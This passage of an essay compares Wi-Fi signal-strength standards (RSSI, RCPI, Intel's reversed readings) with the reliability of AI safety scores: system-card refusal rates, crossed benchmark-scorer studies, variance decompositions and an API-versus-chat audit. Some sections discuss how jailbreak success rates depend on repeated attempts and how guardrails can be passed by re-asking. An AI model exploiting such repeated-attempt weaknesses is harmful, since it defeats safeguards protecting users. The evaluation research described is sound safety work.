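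Devices also record RCPI when they roam. In Hart's text, the log entry for a move contains the RCPI of the last measured frame from the old access point and the first from the new one. If the codes are 70 and 110, the laptop has moved from a signal of −75 dBm to one of −55 dBm. If the laptop fails to join the new access point, the entry instead contains the RCPI of the latest frame from that access point.

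Mesh networks, in which several access points cover one home, can use beacon reports to steer devices. The steering software requests a list of the access points a laptop can detect, then moves the laptop to a better one. Jeganath, who worked for the gateway maker Technicolor Connected Home, was developing such software for the Wi-Fi Alliance's EasyMesh standard, and beacon reports were a key input. He found that some laptops reported RCPI in reverse, with lower values for stronger signals.

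### Intel cards with reversed readings

Jeganath, a customer, described the fault in an undated thread on Intel's support forum, where support staff replied. According to Jeganath, a Dell laptop with an Intel Wireless-AC 9560 card sent very low RCPI codes for nearby access points and codes close to 220, the top of the scale, for distant ones.

Jeganath checked this by running the same software with phones from Samsung, OnePlus and Redmi, all of which sent correct reports, and by using inSSIDer, a program that displays the strength of nearby networks. Jeganath also quoted the table of codes from the 2016 edition of the standard, in which a higher code means more power.

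Intel's support staff first suggested a newer driver from Dell. Jeganath installed it and saw the same fault. A second Dell laptop, with an Intel AX200 card, also sent incorrect reports, and another forum user had the same problem with a 9560. Intel passed the case to its engineers and later supplied a test driver, and Jeganath reported that it fixed the fault. This suggests that the mistake was in the software, not the radio.

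A fault like this does more harm than an error of a few decibels. Access points received at −40 dBm and −80 dBm should get the codes 140 and 60. If a card reverses their order, steering software will move the laptop to the weaker access point. RSSI was good enough for comparing readings from the same card, but with this fault even those comparisons are wrong.

The published scale made the fault easy to prove. Jeganath could compare Intel's codes with a table in the standard without knowing how the card produced them. RSSI had no such table. But the definition didn't stop Intel from releasing the driver. An engineer could have caught the mistake by feeding the card a strong signal and a weak one and checking which got the higher code.

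### Wi-Fi 6 and the accuracy of RSSI

The next accuracy limits came with Wi-Fi 6 (802.11ax), and the committee applied them to RSSI. Wi-Fi 6 lets several devices transmit to an access point at once, each on its own part of the channel, after the access point sends a trigger frame. Errors in transmit power or RSSI can cause excessive interference during these joint transmissions, according to Ward's *IEEE 802.11ax Technology Introduction*, an April 2020 white paper from the test-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz.

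RSSI matters here because a device uses it to decide how loudly to answer. A later patent document, *Transmission Power Control For Distributed-Tone Resource Units And Multi-Resource Units*, gives the basic rule, subject to several upper limits:

transmit power = path loss + target RSSI

The path loss is how many decibels the signal loses between the access point and the device. The target RSSI is the strength at which the device's reply should reach the access point. If the access point transmits at 20 dBm and the device receives the signal at −50 dBm, the path loss is 70 dB. For a target of −60 dBm, the device should then transmit at 10 dBm.

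If the device reads RSSI 5 dB too low, it calculates a path loss of 75 dB and transmits at 15 dBm, so its signal arrives at −55 dBm. If a second device at the same distance reads 5 dB too high, it transmits at 5 dBm and its signal arrives at −65 dBm. The two signals should arrive equally strong, but the first is ten times as powerful as the second and can drown it out.

Ward lists separate limits for Class A devices, which are carefully calibrated, and Class B devices, which are cheap and may not be calibrated at all. Each device that supports these joint transmissions has to declare its class.

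| Error limit in Wi-Fi 6 | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| RSSI reading | ±3 dB | ±5 dB |
| Transmit power | ±3 dB | ±9 dB |
| Change in power from one joint transmission to the next | None | ±3 dB |

The errors in reading and transmitting can add up, so a class A answer can arrive up to 6 dB too strong or too weak, and a class B answer up to 14 dB. Two class B answers with the same target can therefore differ by up to 28 dB, a factor of about 630.

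The last limit makes class B devices easier to manage. If an answer arrives 10 dB too strong, the access point can lower that device's target by 10 dB for the next transmission. This works only if the device reduces its power by close to 10 dB, and the limit allows an error of at most 3 dB in that change.

For joint transmissions, RSSI gained much of what Kwak and Dick had complained it lacked. The device measures it in the preamble, and the error limits apply to signals from −82 dBm up to −20 dBm in the 2.4 GHz band, or −30 dBm in the 5 GHz band. Ward defines the error as the difference between RSSI and the received power, so an engineer can test the reading. RSSI must therefore be convertible to dBm here, although its general definition, which Kim did not change, is still unitless.

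Ward worked from the IEEE's draft of Wi-Fi 6 and credits the two classes to a January 2016 IEEE submission by Arjun Bharadwaj on joint uplink transmissions. Koepp's 2021 slides, *Empowering the mobile device experience with Wi-Fi6E/7 and UWB*, also list the RSSI limits under accurate power control for these transmissions, but Koepp works for the same company as Ward, so this isn't independent confirmation. RF Wireless World's *Transmit Power Accuracy & RSSI Measurement in WiFi 7 (IEEE 802.11be)* gives the same two RSSI limits for Wi-Fi 7.

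### The RCPI requirement in Wi-Fi 8

Wi-Fi 8 is often said to introduce the first mandatory test of RCPI accuracy. RF Wireless World's *Wi-Fi 8 EVM & RCPI Accuracy* makes this claim and links the need for precise power reporting to coordination between access points. The same site's *Wi-Fi 8 Physical Layer Testing* also presents the requirement as a first.

This is wrong as a statement about Wi-Fi in general. Kim quotes text already in the 2022 draft of the standard, under which RCPI "shall" meet the 5 dB limit. In an IEEE standard, "shall" marks a mandatory requirement. The rules for millimetre-wave radios also recommended that the relative error between readings taken within one second of each other be less than 1 dB. The other types of radio had no such limit on repeatability.

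The claim is correct if it compares Wi-Fi 8 only with Wi-Fi 7. Fang explains that one section of the Wi-Fi 8 draft is the same as its Wi-Fi 7 counterpart except for the added RCPI requirement. Ward and Köpp's white paper, *Setting new performance standards with IEEE 802.11bn*, likewise describes the Wi-Fi 8 tests as the Wi-Fi 7 tests extended to include accurate RCPI. RF Wireless World cites this white paper, so "first" may have begun as a comparison with Wi-Fi 7. If the committee accepts Brian's proposal, Wi-Fi 7 will get an RCPI definition as well.

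"Mandatory" could also mean that every device must comply. In Hart's text, a radio supplied RCPI only when radio measurement was switched on, and the list of features that makers declare put RCPI among the "radio management extensions". Fang's requirement has no such condition, but it would apply to more devices only if the final Wi-Fi 8 standard doesn't include the condition elsewhere.

The link to coordination between access points has less support. *PDT PHY Reciver specification* (Fang, Baik and colleagues, 2024), the first proposed text for Wi-Fi 8 receivers, contained no RCPI requirement, although Kim was one of its authors. Its section on how a device decides whether a channel is free had headings but almost no content, and one reader asked the group to fill it in. Another asked that devices account for the extra 3 dB of power at the start of long-range frames when deciding whether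 the channel is free or at what power they may transmit over a neighbouring network.

Fang added the RCPI requirement in response to these two comments. Neither the comments nor Fang's reply mentions coordination between access points, and the comments don't mention RCPI either. Ward and Köpp describe coordination as a separate feature of Wi-Fi 8 and do not link it to RCPI. The tolerance is the same 5 dB that Kwak proposed in 2005, so it isn't evidence of a new need for precision.

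Fang's text also limits the error in RCPI but gives no test for it. It specifies where to measure, but not which signal strengths to try or how many frames to send. For sensitivity, the weakest signal that a receiver must handle, it specifies how to cable the two devices together, how long the packets must be, and that fewer than 10% of them may fail.

Wi-Fi 8 is still a draft, so its wording on RCPI could change. According to IEEE 802.11's *WG initial ballot on P802.11bn/D2.0 has closed* (2026), the second full draft passed on September 2, 2026 with 76.5% approval, just above the required 75%, and drew 8,016 comments. IEEE 802.11's *IEEE P802.11-Task Group BN (UHR) Meeting Update* lists a vote on the third draft for January 2027 and final approval for May 2028.

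### Whether dependence led to enforcement

One explanation for this history is that engineers enforced accuracy once other devices depended on the measurement. If so, AI developers might accept error limits on their scores only when somebody else's decisions depend on those scores. The Wi-Fi record supports part of this explanation.

Wi-Fi 6 is the best example. Before it, a laptop that misread RSSI mainly hurt its own connection, for example by staying with a poor access point. When Wi-Fi 6 devices send frames together, the same error makes the laptop transmit at too high a power and damages the other devices' frames. Ward gives this interference as the reason for the limits.

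RCPI doesn't fit the explanation as well. The 2005 drafts gave it a 5 dB tolerance, years before any 802.11k devices existed to depend on it. Kwak may have written the tolerance because other devices were going to use RCPI, which was meant to let access points act on a laptop's reports. But dependence would then explain only why the limit was written, not whether products met it. Steering software later did depend on RCPI, and Intel's reversed readings still reached customers.

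The way the fault was found does support a weaker form of the explanation. Jeganath, who found it, was building a product that needed correct readings from other companies' devices, and so had a reason to check their RCPI codes against the standard. A laptop's owner would probably have noticed only a bad connection, and had no reason to look at the codes.

The more recent RCPI requirements look like ordinary maintenance. Kim wrote the definitions for Wi-Fi 5 and 6 in response to a reader who noticed that they were missing and suggested copying the text for an older type of radio. Fang's requirement for Wi-Fi 8 helped fill an incomplete section. Correct readings of a neighbour's signal affect other networks, but neither Kim nor Fang gives this as the reason for limiting the error in RCPI.

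Cost also influenced the limits. In Wi-Fi 6, an error from a cheap device can disturb a joint transmission as much as one from an expensive device, yet the cheap device is allowed a larger error. Ward explains that the two classes, A and B, exist to accommodate both ends of the market. The class B limit on RSSI is the same as the limit on RCPI, so only class A devices had to measure more accurately than the RCPI limit required.

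"Enforced" is also a strong word for these documents, which only set limits. A limit is enforced when somebody tests devices and a failure has consequences. Ward and Köpp report that the receiver tests for Wi-Fi 8 include RCPI accuracy, but they work for a company that sells the test equipment and do not mention any device that failed. In Jeganath's case, the only pressure on Intel came from a customer who complained.

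## Finding out how far AI safety scores disagree

Lui and Li tested every Wi-Fi card against the same access point at the same distances, so they could show that the cards' readings disagreed. The scores in AI system cards don't allow this comparison, because developers mostly test their own models with their own prompts. To learn how far safety tests disagree, someone has to run several of them on the same models.

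### What two developers' cards report

OpenAI and Anthropic both report how often a model responds safely to harmful requests. In the table below, OpenAI's details come from its card for GPT-6 Astra. For Anthropic, the name "harmless response rate" comes from its card for Claude Opus 5, and the two set-ups in the last row are those it tested for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since published a card for version 5.2 of both models, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

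| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the score | Safe completion rate | Harmless response rate |
| Prompts | Conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use | Single harmful requests |
| What passes | Responses and actions that OpenAI's safety policies allow | Harmless responses to requests that break Anthropic's rules |
| Direction | Higher is better | Higher is better |
| System tested | The model without system-level safeguards | The model alone, and again on claude.ai |

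Both scores are one minus an unsafe rate, but the prompts differ in difficulty. OpenAI built its set around cases that its existing models handled badly, because its older tests had become too easy. Anthropic's scores have been close to 100% for some time. It reported 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, and when a later model reached 99.78%, Mowshowitz called the test saturated in *Claude Opus 4.5*. A model that scores 90% on OpenAI's prompts could therefore be safer than one that scores 99% on Anthropic's.

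Each company also grades against its own policies, so a response that one company allows might count as a failure at the other. The system around the model affects scores too. Safety instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so a score from there shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's score for a model without safeguards.

Even one developer's scores are hard to compare over time. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the card's appendix, the model's harmless response rate was 97.84%, but Anthropic had changed the test categories since earlier cards. It added illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, and merged two child-safety tests.

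Changes to a safety test can move a model's overall score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model scores 90% in one category and 100% in nine others, for an average of 99%. If the developer splits the weak category into two and the model scores 90% in both, the average falls to 98.2%. OpenAI warns readers not to compare its new results directly with scores in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and prompts change.

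The most reliable comparison is between two models in the same table of the same card, but it can still favour the newer model. Two equally safe models might each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, with only 20 failures in common. If the developer builds its next test from the 100 prompts the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one scores 80%.

OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its fixed set of jailbreak tests, where it expects lower refusal rates from the older models because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat past GPT models. The same effect may partly explain the large gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber jailbreaks.

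Readers also need the number of prompts. A score of 99.78% means about two failures with 1,000 prompts and 110 with 50,000. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests. In its description of the harder prompts from real use, it doesn't give the number of prompts and says only that results are "subject to some variation".

### Crossing five prompt sets with five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) combined the prompts from each of five published safety tests with the scorers from all five. The tests were HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so you might expect them to measure the same thing. A reader could repeat the study as follows.

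1. Split each test into its prompt set and its scorer.
2. Choose models that range from very safe to very unsafe, with several in between. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three were "abliterated" models, altered so that they rarely refuse. The other six were fine-tuned models, which their makers had trained further, in some cases for finance or medicine.
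3. Run every prompt through every model once and save the response. Khan and Hadfield-Menell set the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to 0.6.
4. Give every saved response to all five scorers. This produces 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer, five of which are the original tests.
5. Convert each verdict to safe or unsafe. Three of the scorers already give a yes or no. For HEx-PHI, which grades from 1 to 5, a response counts as unsafe from 4 upwards. Khan and Hadfield-Menell give no cut-off for StrongREJECT, which grades from 0 to 1, so you would have to choose one.
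6. Calculate each model's unsafe rate in every combination.
7. For each model and prompt set, calculate the standard deviation of the unsafe rates across scorers. Then do the same for each scorer across prompt sets.
8. Rank the models in every combination and compare the rankings.

The fourth step matters most. All the scorers judge the same saved responses, so a difference between two scorers on one prompt set can't come from a model answering differently the second time.

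| Scorer | Judge | What it looks for | Result on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific, convincing answer | 0.211 | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | An ethical concern | 0.568 | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Degree of help that violates policy | 2.508 out of 5 | about 0.29 |
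| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Specific harmful details | 0.201 | about 0.12 |

The last column shows results for a single set of responses. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of them unsafe, and the JailbreakBench scorer rated 12% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave rates near the maximum on the other tests' prompts, so the high rate comes mainly from the scorer rather than from unusually provocative questions.

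The table also shows that the crossing is necessary, because scores on each benchmark's own prompts can't be used to tell which scorer is harsher. StrongREJECT is harsher on the ForbiddenQuestions responses, at 0.45 against HarmEval's 0.35, even though it gives 0.211 on its own prompts and HarmEval gives 0.568 on its own.

HarmEval, HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT all use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, yet their scores on these responses differ by up to 16 percentage points. The gap must therefore come from the instructions, the rubric, the scale or the cut-off. A developer that names its judge but doesn't publish the rubric has left out something that can change the score a lot.

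### Scorers, prompts and rankings

Across the 13 models, the unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the models. The difference was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive because the sample is small. The gap was wider for abliterated models and those fine-tuned for a particular field than for ordinary chat models.

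The ForbiddenQuestions scorer alone probably did not produce this result. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded it from comparisons that depend on telling models apart, and although they don't say whether this was one of them, their other figures suggest that it was. JailbreakBench's prompts had an average standard deviation of only 0.108 across scorers, which would be impossible if one scorer gave rates near 1 and another gave about 0.2.

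JailbreakBench's scores varied least when the prompts changed, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to JailbreakBench's strict requirement for specific harmful details. Another possible reason is that a strict scorer gives low rates, which have less room to vary; a scorer that never marked anything unsafe would have a standard deviation of zero but would be useless.

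The prompts affected how much the scorers disagreed. HarmEval used an older toxicity filter to pick prompts with highly toxic wording, and the scorers differed most on the responses to these, with a standard deviation of 0.197. StrongREJECT picked prompts with specific answers that a judge can check, and the standard deviation for those responses was 0.107. Someone writing a standard could therefore reduce disagreement through the choice of prompts, but this would leave out ambiguous requests that people really make.

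Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models from least safe (1st) to safest (13th), leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. The ranks at the extremes hardly changed. Gemma-2-IT, an ordinary chat model, stayed between 11th and 13th, and two of the abliterated models stayed between 1st and 4th.

The middle of the ranking was less stable. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, ranged over nine places depending on the prompts and scorer. Meditron3 and Llama-Finance-8B each ranged over six. A buyer could therefore use any of the tests to spot a model with its refusals removed, but two tests might rank a pair of middling models in opposite orders.

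Some of this movement could be chance. Models in the middle may have such similar unsafe rates that a few different responses would swap their places. Khan and Hadfield-Menell generated each response only once, so their data can't show how much the rankings would move if they repeated the same test.

Their study also doesn't measure how large the disagreement is for the models in current system cards. The chat models they tested are small, and frontier models may give longer and more hedged answers that are harder to judge. The judges are also old, and developers with better judges might disagree less. The study compares whole scorers, each made up of a judge, instructions, a rubric, a scale and examples, so it can't trace a difference to one component, except among the three scorers that share a judge. It also has no human verdicts on the responses, so it can't show which scorer is right.

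### Gringras's variance study

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested larger models and asked a broader question. He ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, through four benchmarks. Three cover social bias, common misconceptions, and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user). The fourth checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound similar.

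Gringras also varied the scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. A model could answer directly, work in a loop with simple tools, revise its answer after criticism from a second copy of itself, or split the question into parts and combine the results. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 responses.

Gringras used a variance decomposition to find out what the scores depend on. Each response counts as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and their overall mean. He fitted statistical models with and without each factor, such as the choice of benchmark. A factor's share is the variation it explains divided by the total.

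| Source of variation | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% | Some tests have lower safe rates for all models |
| Model and benchmark together | 1.9% | Gaps between models change from test to test |
| Model | 1.5% | Some models are safer on average |
| Scaffold and benchmark together | 1.5% | A scaffold helps on one test and hurts on another |
| Model and scaffold together | 0.5% | A scaffold affects some models more than others |
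| Scaffold | 0.5% | A scaffold has the same effect everywhere |
| Everything else | 77.6% | Mainly differences between individual responses |

A share as small as 1.5% can represent a gap between models that would matter to any buyer. If two models have safe rates of 80% and 70% on the same number of prompts, the difference between them explains only 1.3% of the variation. The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, and the variance between the models is 0.05², or 0.0025. Gringras makes the same point about scaffolds. Their average effect is tiny, but changing the scaffold moved DeepSeek V3.2's score on the misconceptions test by up to 47.5 percentage points.

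The 77.6% includes differences between easy and hard questions, so it isn't a measure of random noise either. It would be large even if every model repeated its own answers exactly on every run, because an 80% safe rate is still an average of ones and zeros.

The more useful comparison is between the shares for the model alone and for the model and benchmark together. The second is slightly larger, so a model's standing depends on the test about as much as on the model. To see what this means for an overall safety score, Gringras calculated a generalisability coefficient, which *AI Cartography* (2026) defines as the "true" variance divided by the variance you would expect to observe:

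G = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Here the true variance comes from differences between models that hold across tests and scaffolds, and the error variance comes from differences that change with the tester's choices. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model doesn't add to the error variance, because it doesn't change the gaps between the models' scores. If G were 1, other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind would rank the models in the same order, and if G were 0, the average score would not help predict that order.

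In March 2026, Gringras reported a G of 0.000, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as evidence of near-zero generalisability. That figure is out of date because Gringras later removed 2,696 faulty records, including 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini, and left Gemini out of this calculation. G is now 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

He estimates the true variance at about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between models. A G of 0.251 then implies an error variance of about 0.0021, or a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The choice of tests and scaffolds therefore affects a model's average more than the stable differences between models do.

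Using twelve benchmarks instead of four would cut the error from the choice of benchmark to a third of its current size. If all the error came from that choice, it would fall to about 0.0007, and G would rise to 0.50. Gringras's projection, which also doubles the number of scaffolds, is 0.51. Both values are still too low by the standards of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which sets thresholds of 0.70 for judgements about groups and 0.80 for judgements about individuals.

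These results come from only five models, which is why the interval is so wide. The estimate also shifts with small changes to the analysis. G is 0.58 without the sycophancy test, and 0.37 with a method that can include the remaining Gemini results. Gringras concludes that his data aren't enough to tell whether an overall safety score is reliable, which is a much weaker claim than saying that safety tests don't generalise.

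There is also a reason to expect a low G here. Tests of social bias and sycophancy measure different properties, so models can rank differently on them without either test being wrong. Gringras's result is an argument against averaging different properties into one score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's result is more worrying for a standard, because their five tests are supposed to cover the same kind of harm.

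### Noise, scale or a different quantity

Two scorers can disagree in ways that need different remedies. If scorer A gives four models unsafe rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and scorer B gives them 25%, 45%, 65% and 85%, doubling A's rates and adding 5 points gives B's. The scorers differ only in scale, like two Wi-Fi cards with a known conversion. If B instead gives the second model 65% and the third 45%, no conversion that preserves A's order will work. Either one of the results is due to chance or the scorers are measuring different things.

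Noise from the scorer seems to be the smallest part of the disagreement. When Gringras had the same judge grade 10,870 responses again, it gave the same label 98.3% of the time. The changed labels could move an unsafe rate by at most 1.7 points, while Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers differed by tens of points. But this check covers only one judge and doesn't measure how much a model's responses vary between runs.

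Differences in strictness account for much more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates two kinds of disagreement between judges on AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons. Differences in overall strictness explain 43.8% of the variance. Disagreements about particular responses, where one judge is harsh on an answer that another lets pass, explain another 16.7%. So nearly three quarters of the variation that involves the judges comes from overall strictness, which a conversion could in principle reduce.

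This fits the finding in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) that differences in the judges' calibration cancel when you compare models. If a judge adds 10 points to every model's unsafe rate, the gap between two models stays the same. In that study, the model under test explained more of the variation than the judge did, even among models that differed only in size.

A conversion only works, though, if the scores distinguish between models. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gives nearly every model a rate close to 1, so nobody can use its result to work out what another scorer would have given. The top of Cisco's RSSI table has the same problem.

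Part of the disagreement that remains after correcting for strictness comes from differences in what the scorers count as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. Some asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. One scorer counted any substantial explanation as unsafe, while another counted only step-by-step help. The scorers also disagreed about responses that refused a request but then explained the topic. They agreed more on concrete harms such as fraud than on privacy.

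The form of the question can also change what a test measures. Gringras gave models the same sycophancy questions with and without answer options. GPT-5.2 scored best with the options, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored best without them. Part of this change in ranking may come from the scoring, since multiple-choice replies can be checked against an answer key but free-text replies need a judge. Gringras has not resolved the scoring errors in the free-text tests.

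Some disagreement comes from scoring mistakes. Gringras found a bug in his own text-matching code that had created a false gap of 48 percentage points in a test of factual recall. In the social bias test, Llama 4 Maverick often reasoned at length before answering, and the scoring software could record an answer mentioned along the way as the final one. When Gringras took the last answer instead, the model's accuracy in one set-up rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. A conversion formula would have hidden these errors by treating them as part of the scale.

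None of these studies separates noise, scale and differences in definition on the same data, but a laboratory could do so by adding three steps to the crossed design. It would first generate and score every response several times to see how far the rates move when nothing else changes. It would then fit a conversion between two scorers on half of the models and test it on the other half. Finally, if the converted rates still differed by more than the repeats did, people would read the responses behind the gap and decide whether the cause was a bug or a rubric that measures something different.

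## Defining the quantity and the test conditions

Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers disagreed partly because they used different definitions of "unsafe". To prevent this, a standard's drafters have to turn a vague phrase such as "harmful compliance" into a measurand before choosing a scorer.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a political science method for this. It separates the background concept (everything people mean by a term), the systematised concept (one explicit definition), the instruments (such as judges and rubrics) and the resulting measurements. They argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, so nobody can tell exactly what the instrument measures.

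Their main example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women and people over 40. They then look for patterns that a reader can recognise, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and count how often each occurs. People with no technical training can join the debate at this stage, because they only need to read a definition.

### Narrowing "harmful compliance"

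A model's help can harm the user, someone else or the public. This example covers only the financial harm that fraud causes to someone other than the user.

The drafter then has to decide which requests belong in the test. In this example, those are requests for material that would help trick a person into handing over money or account details. A question about how a common scam works doesn't belong, since people also need the answer to protect themselves.

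Somebody has to check each prompt against the definition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would not violate it in two. A model that answers harmless prompts labeled "harmful" gets a high unsafe rate without doing anything wrong. A standard could require two reviewers, working separately, to agree that each prompt fits the definition.

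A response counts as unsafe if it contains text that a fraudster could send or read out to a victim, or instructions specific enough to carry out the fraud. The rule must also settle cases on which scorers disagree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found disagreement over prompts in which users ask for ways "I could" get someone's personal details by phone. Some scorers gave weight to the stated intent, and others to how specific the response was. Under this example's rule, only the content of the response counts, so a refusal followed by a usable script is unsafe, and a willing reply that contains only generalities is safe.

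The user's effort matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that compared two ways of getting a model to comply, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and had another model pick the most promising one. For the second, they generated one final response. If a request has a probability p of getting an unsafe response each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe response in K attempts is:

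1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and 392 attempts, this comes to 98%. The two success rates therefore measured different quantities.

You also can't convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for ten without more information. Suppose model A has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, while model B always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. Both have an unsafe rate of 20% with one attempt. With ten attempts per request, A's rate rises to 89% and B's stays at 20%. The example definition allows one attempt and no rewording. A standard could define a second quantity with more attempts to cover persistent criminals.

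The last choice is the population of prompts. Wallach and colleagues distinguish typical use, which shows what an ordinary user is likely to encounter, from adversarial use, which is more helpful to a team building safeguards. The unsafe rate also depends on the mix of prompts within the population. If a model complies with 2% of requests to impersonate a bank and 20% of requests for fake charity appeals, its unsafe rate is 3.8% when charity appeals make up a tenth of the prompts and 11% when they make up half.

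The example uses single messages in English and gives equal weight to ten published types of fraud. Single messages avoid a problem that Wallach and colleagues raise about testing with real conversations. Users' messages depend on the system's earlier replies, so a laboratory can't simply replay one system's conversations with another.

The full measurand could then read:

> The score is the percentage of requests to which the system gives usable help with fraud in a single attempt. Each request is a single English message that asks for material to deceive another person out of money or account details. The ten listed types of fraud have equal weight. The reference point and test conditions are those stated with the result.

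This fits a template from *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities*, which describes such tasks as measuring the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Here the amount is a percentage, the concept is usable help with fraud, and the instances are the system's responses to the requests.

The measurand is defined without reference to a particular judge. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the true criterion for success from the judge, which applies it imperfectly. A laboratory could therefore replace an outdated judge without changing the quantity, much as a Wi-Fi manufacturer can redesign a receiver without changing the meaning of RCPI. But checking the judges would require correct verdicts, perhaps from a panel of fraud investigators working from the written definition.

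### Where to measure

RCPI is a measure of the power at a reference point, the antenna connector. For an AI system, the equivalent point is where the test's text goes in and the response comes out, and it could be in at least three places.

| Reference point | What the test includes | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The model, without added instructions, tools or filters | Whether to release a model for download, or which model to build on |
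| Model with tools and prompting | The model and the software that organises its work | Whether to use a particular agent, or how much help a skilled user could get |
| Deployed product | Everything between the user and the model, including safeguards | Whether to offer or buy the product as it stands |

The bare model is the closest equivalent to the antenna connector, because testing it leaves out everything that other people add. It is the right choice for a model that anyone can download, since users can run it without the developer's filters. For a chatbot on a company's website, the deployed product is more relevant, because users never see the responses that a filter blocks.

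An outside laboratory may not have access to the bare model. It usually sends prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use a model, and it can't see whether the developer has added instructions or filters behind the API. The laboratory therefore depends on the developer to declare what lies between the API and the model.

A test at one reference point also can't replace a test at another. If an antenna cable loses 3 dB, an engineer can add 3 dB to every reading. Gringras found no such fixed correction for scaffolds. The scaffold that splits a question into parts lowered the average safe rate by 7.3 percentage points. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, so a correction that worked for one model would be wrong by 35.6 points for the other.

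Part of the effect arose because this scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it divided a multiple-choice question, so the models working on the parts received an open-ended question. The other two scaffolds each lowered the average by only 0.8 points. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. That would be expensive for a model with thousands of business customers, but a standard could at least forbid a developer from presenting a bare model's score as the score of a product built on it.

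### An audit of ChatGPT through two interfaces

Most developers and researchers run safety tests through an API, while most people use a chat window. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, an August 2026 audit by Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, compared the API and the chat window for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people who used ChatGPT without logging in.

The study used 198 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. Each question was asked three times under every combination of interface (API or chat window) and web search (on or off). This gave 4,812 responses, all within one week.

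| Correct answers | API, no search | Chat, no search | API, search | Chat, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, the chat window did slightly worse than the API on both tests. Turning on search lowered every score, and the API's SafetyBench score fell below the chat window's. The differences between interfaces were statistically significant on SafetyBench but not on BBQ. Encarnación and colleagues describe chat responses to SafetyBench without search as "roughly half as likely" to be correct, but this figure compares odds for the same question, and the scores differ by 2.6 percentage points.

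Some of the disagreement between the API and chat interfaces was ordinary randomness between runs. On SafetyBench without search, two API runs chose different answers 4.3% of the time, and two chat runs did so 8.2% of the time. An API run and a chat run differed 10.3% of the time. Across the two tests, with and without search, disagreement between the interfaces was 1.14 to 1.30 times as high as disagreement within the less consistent interface.

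The text of the responses differed more than the scores did. Without search, 39.1% of the API's SafetyBench responses contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the chat responses. With search, the two interfaces had only 4% of the web pages cited in the text in common for a typical question. A test that counts only correct answers misses these differences, but a false explanation or a bad source could still mislead a user.

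There were only six refusals, too few to compare. They came from four questions, none of which was refused every time. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. This is a good reason to repeat tests, but six refusals are not enough to estimate how often asking again works.

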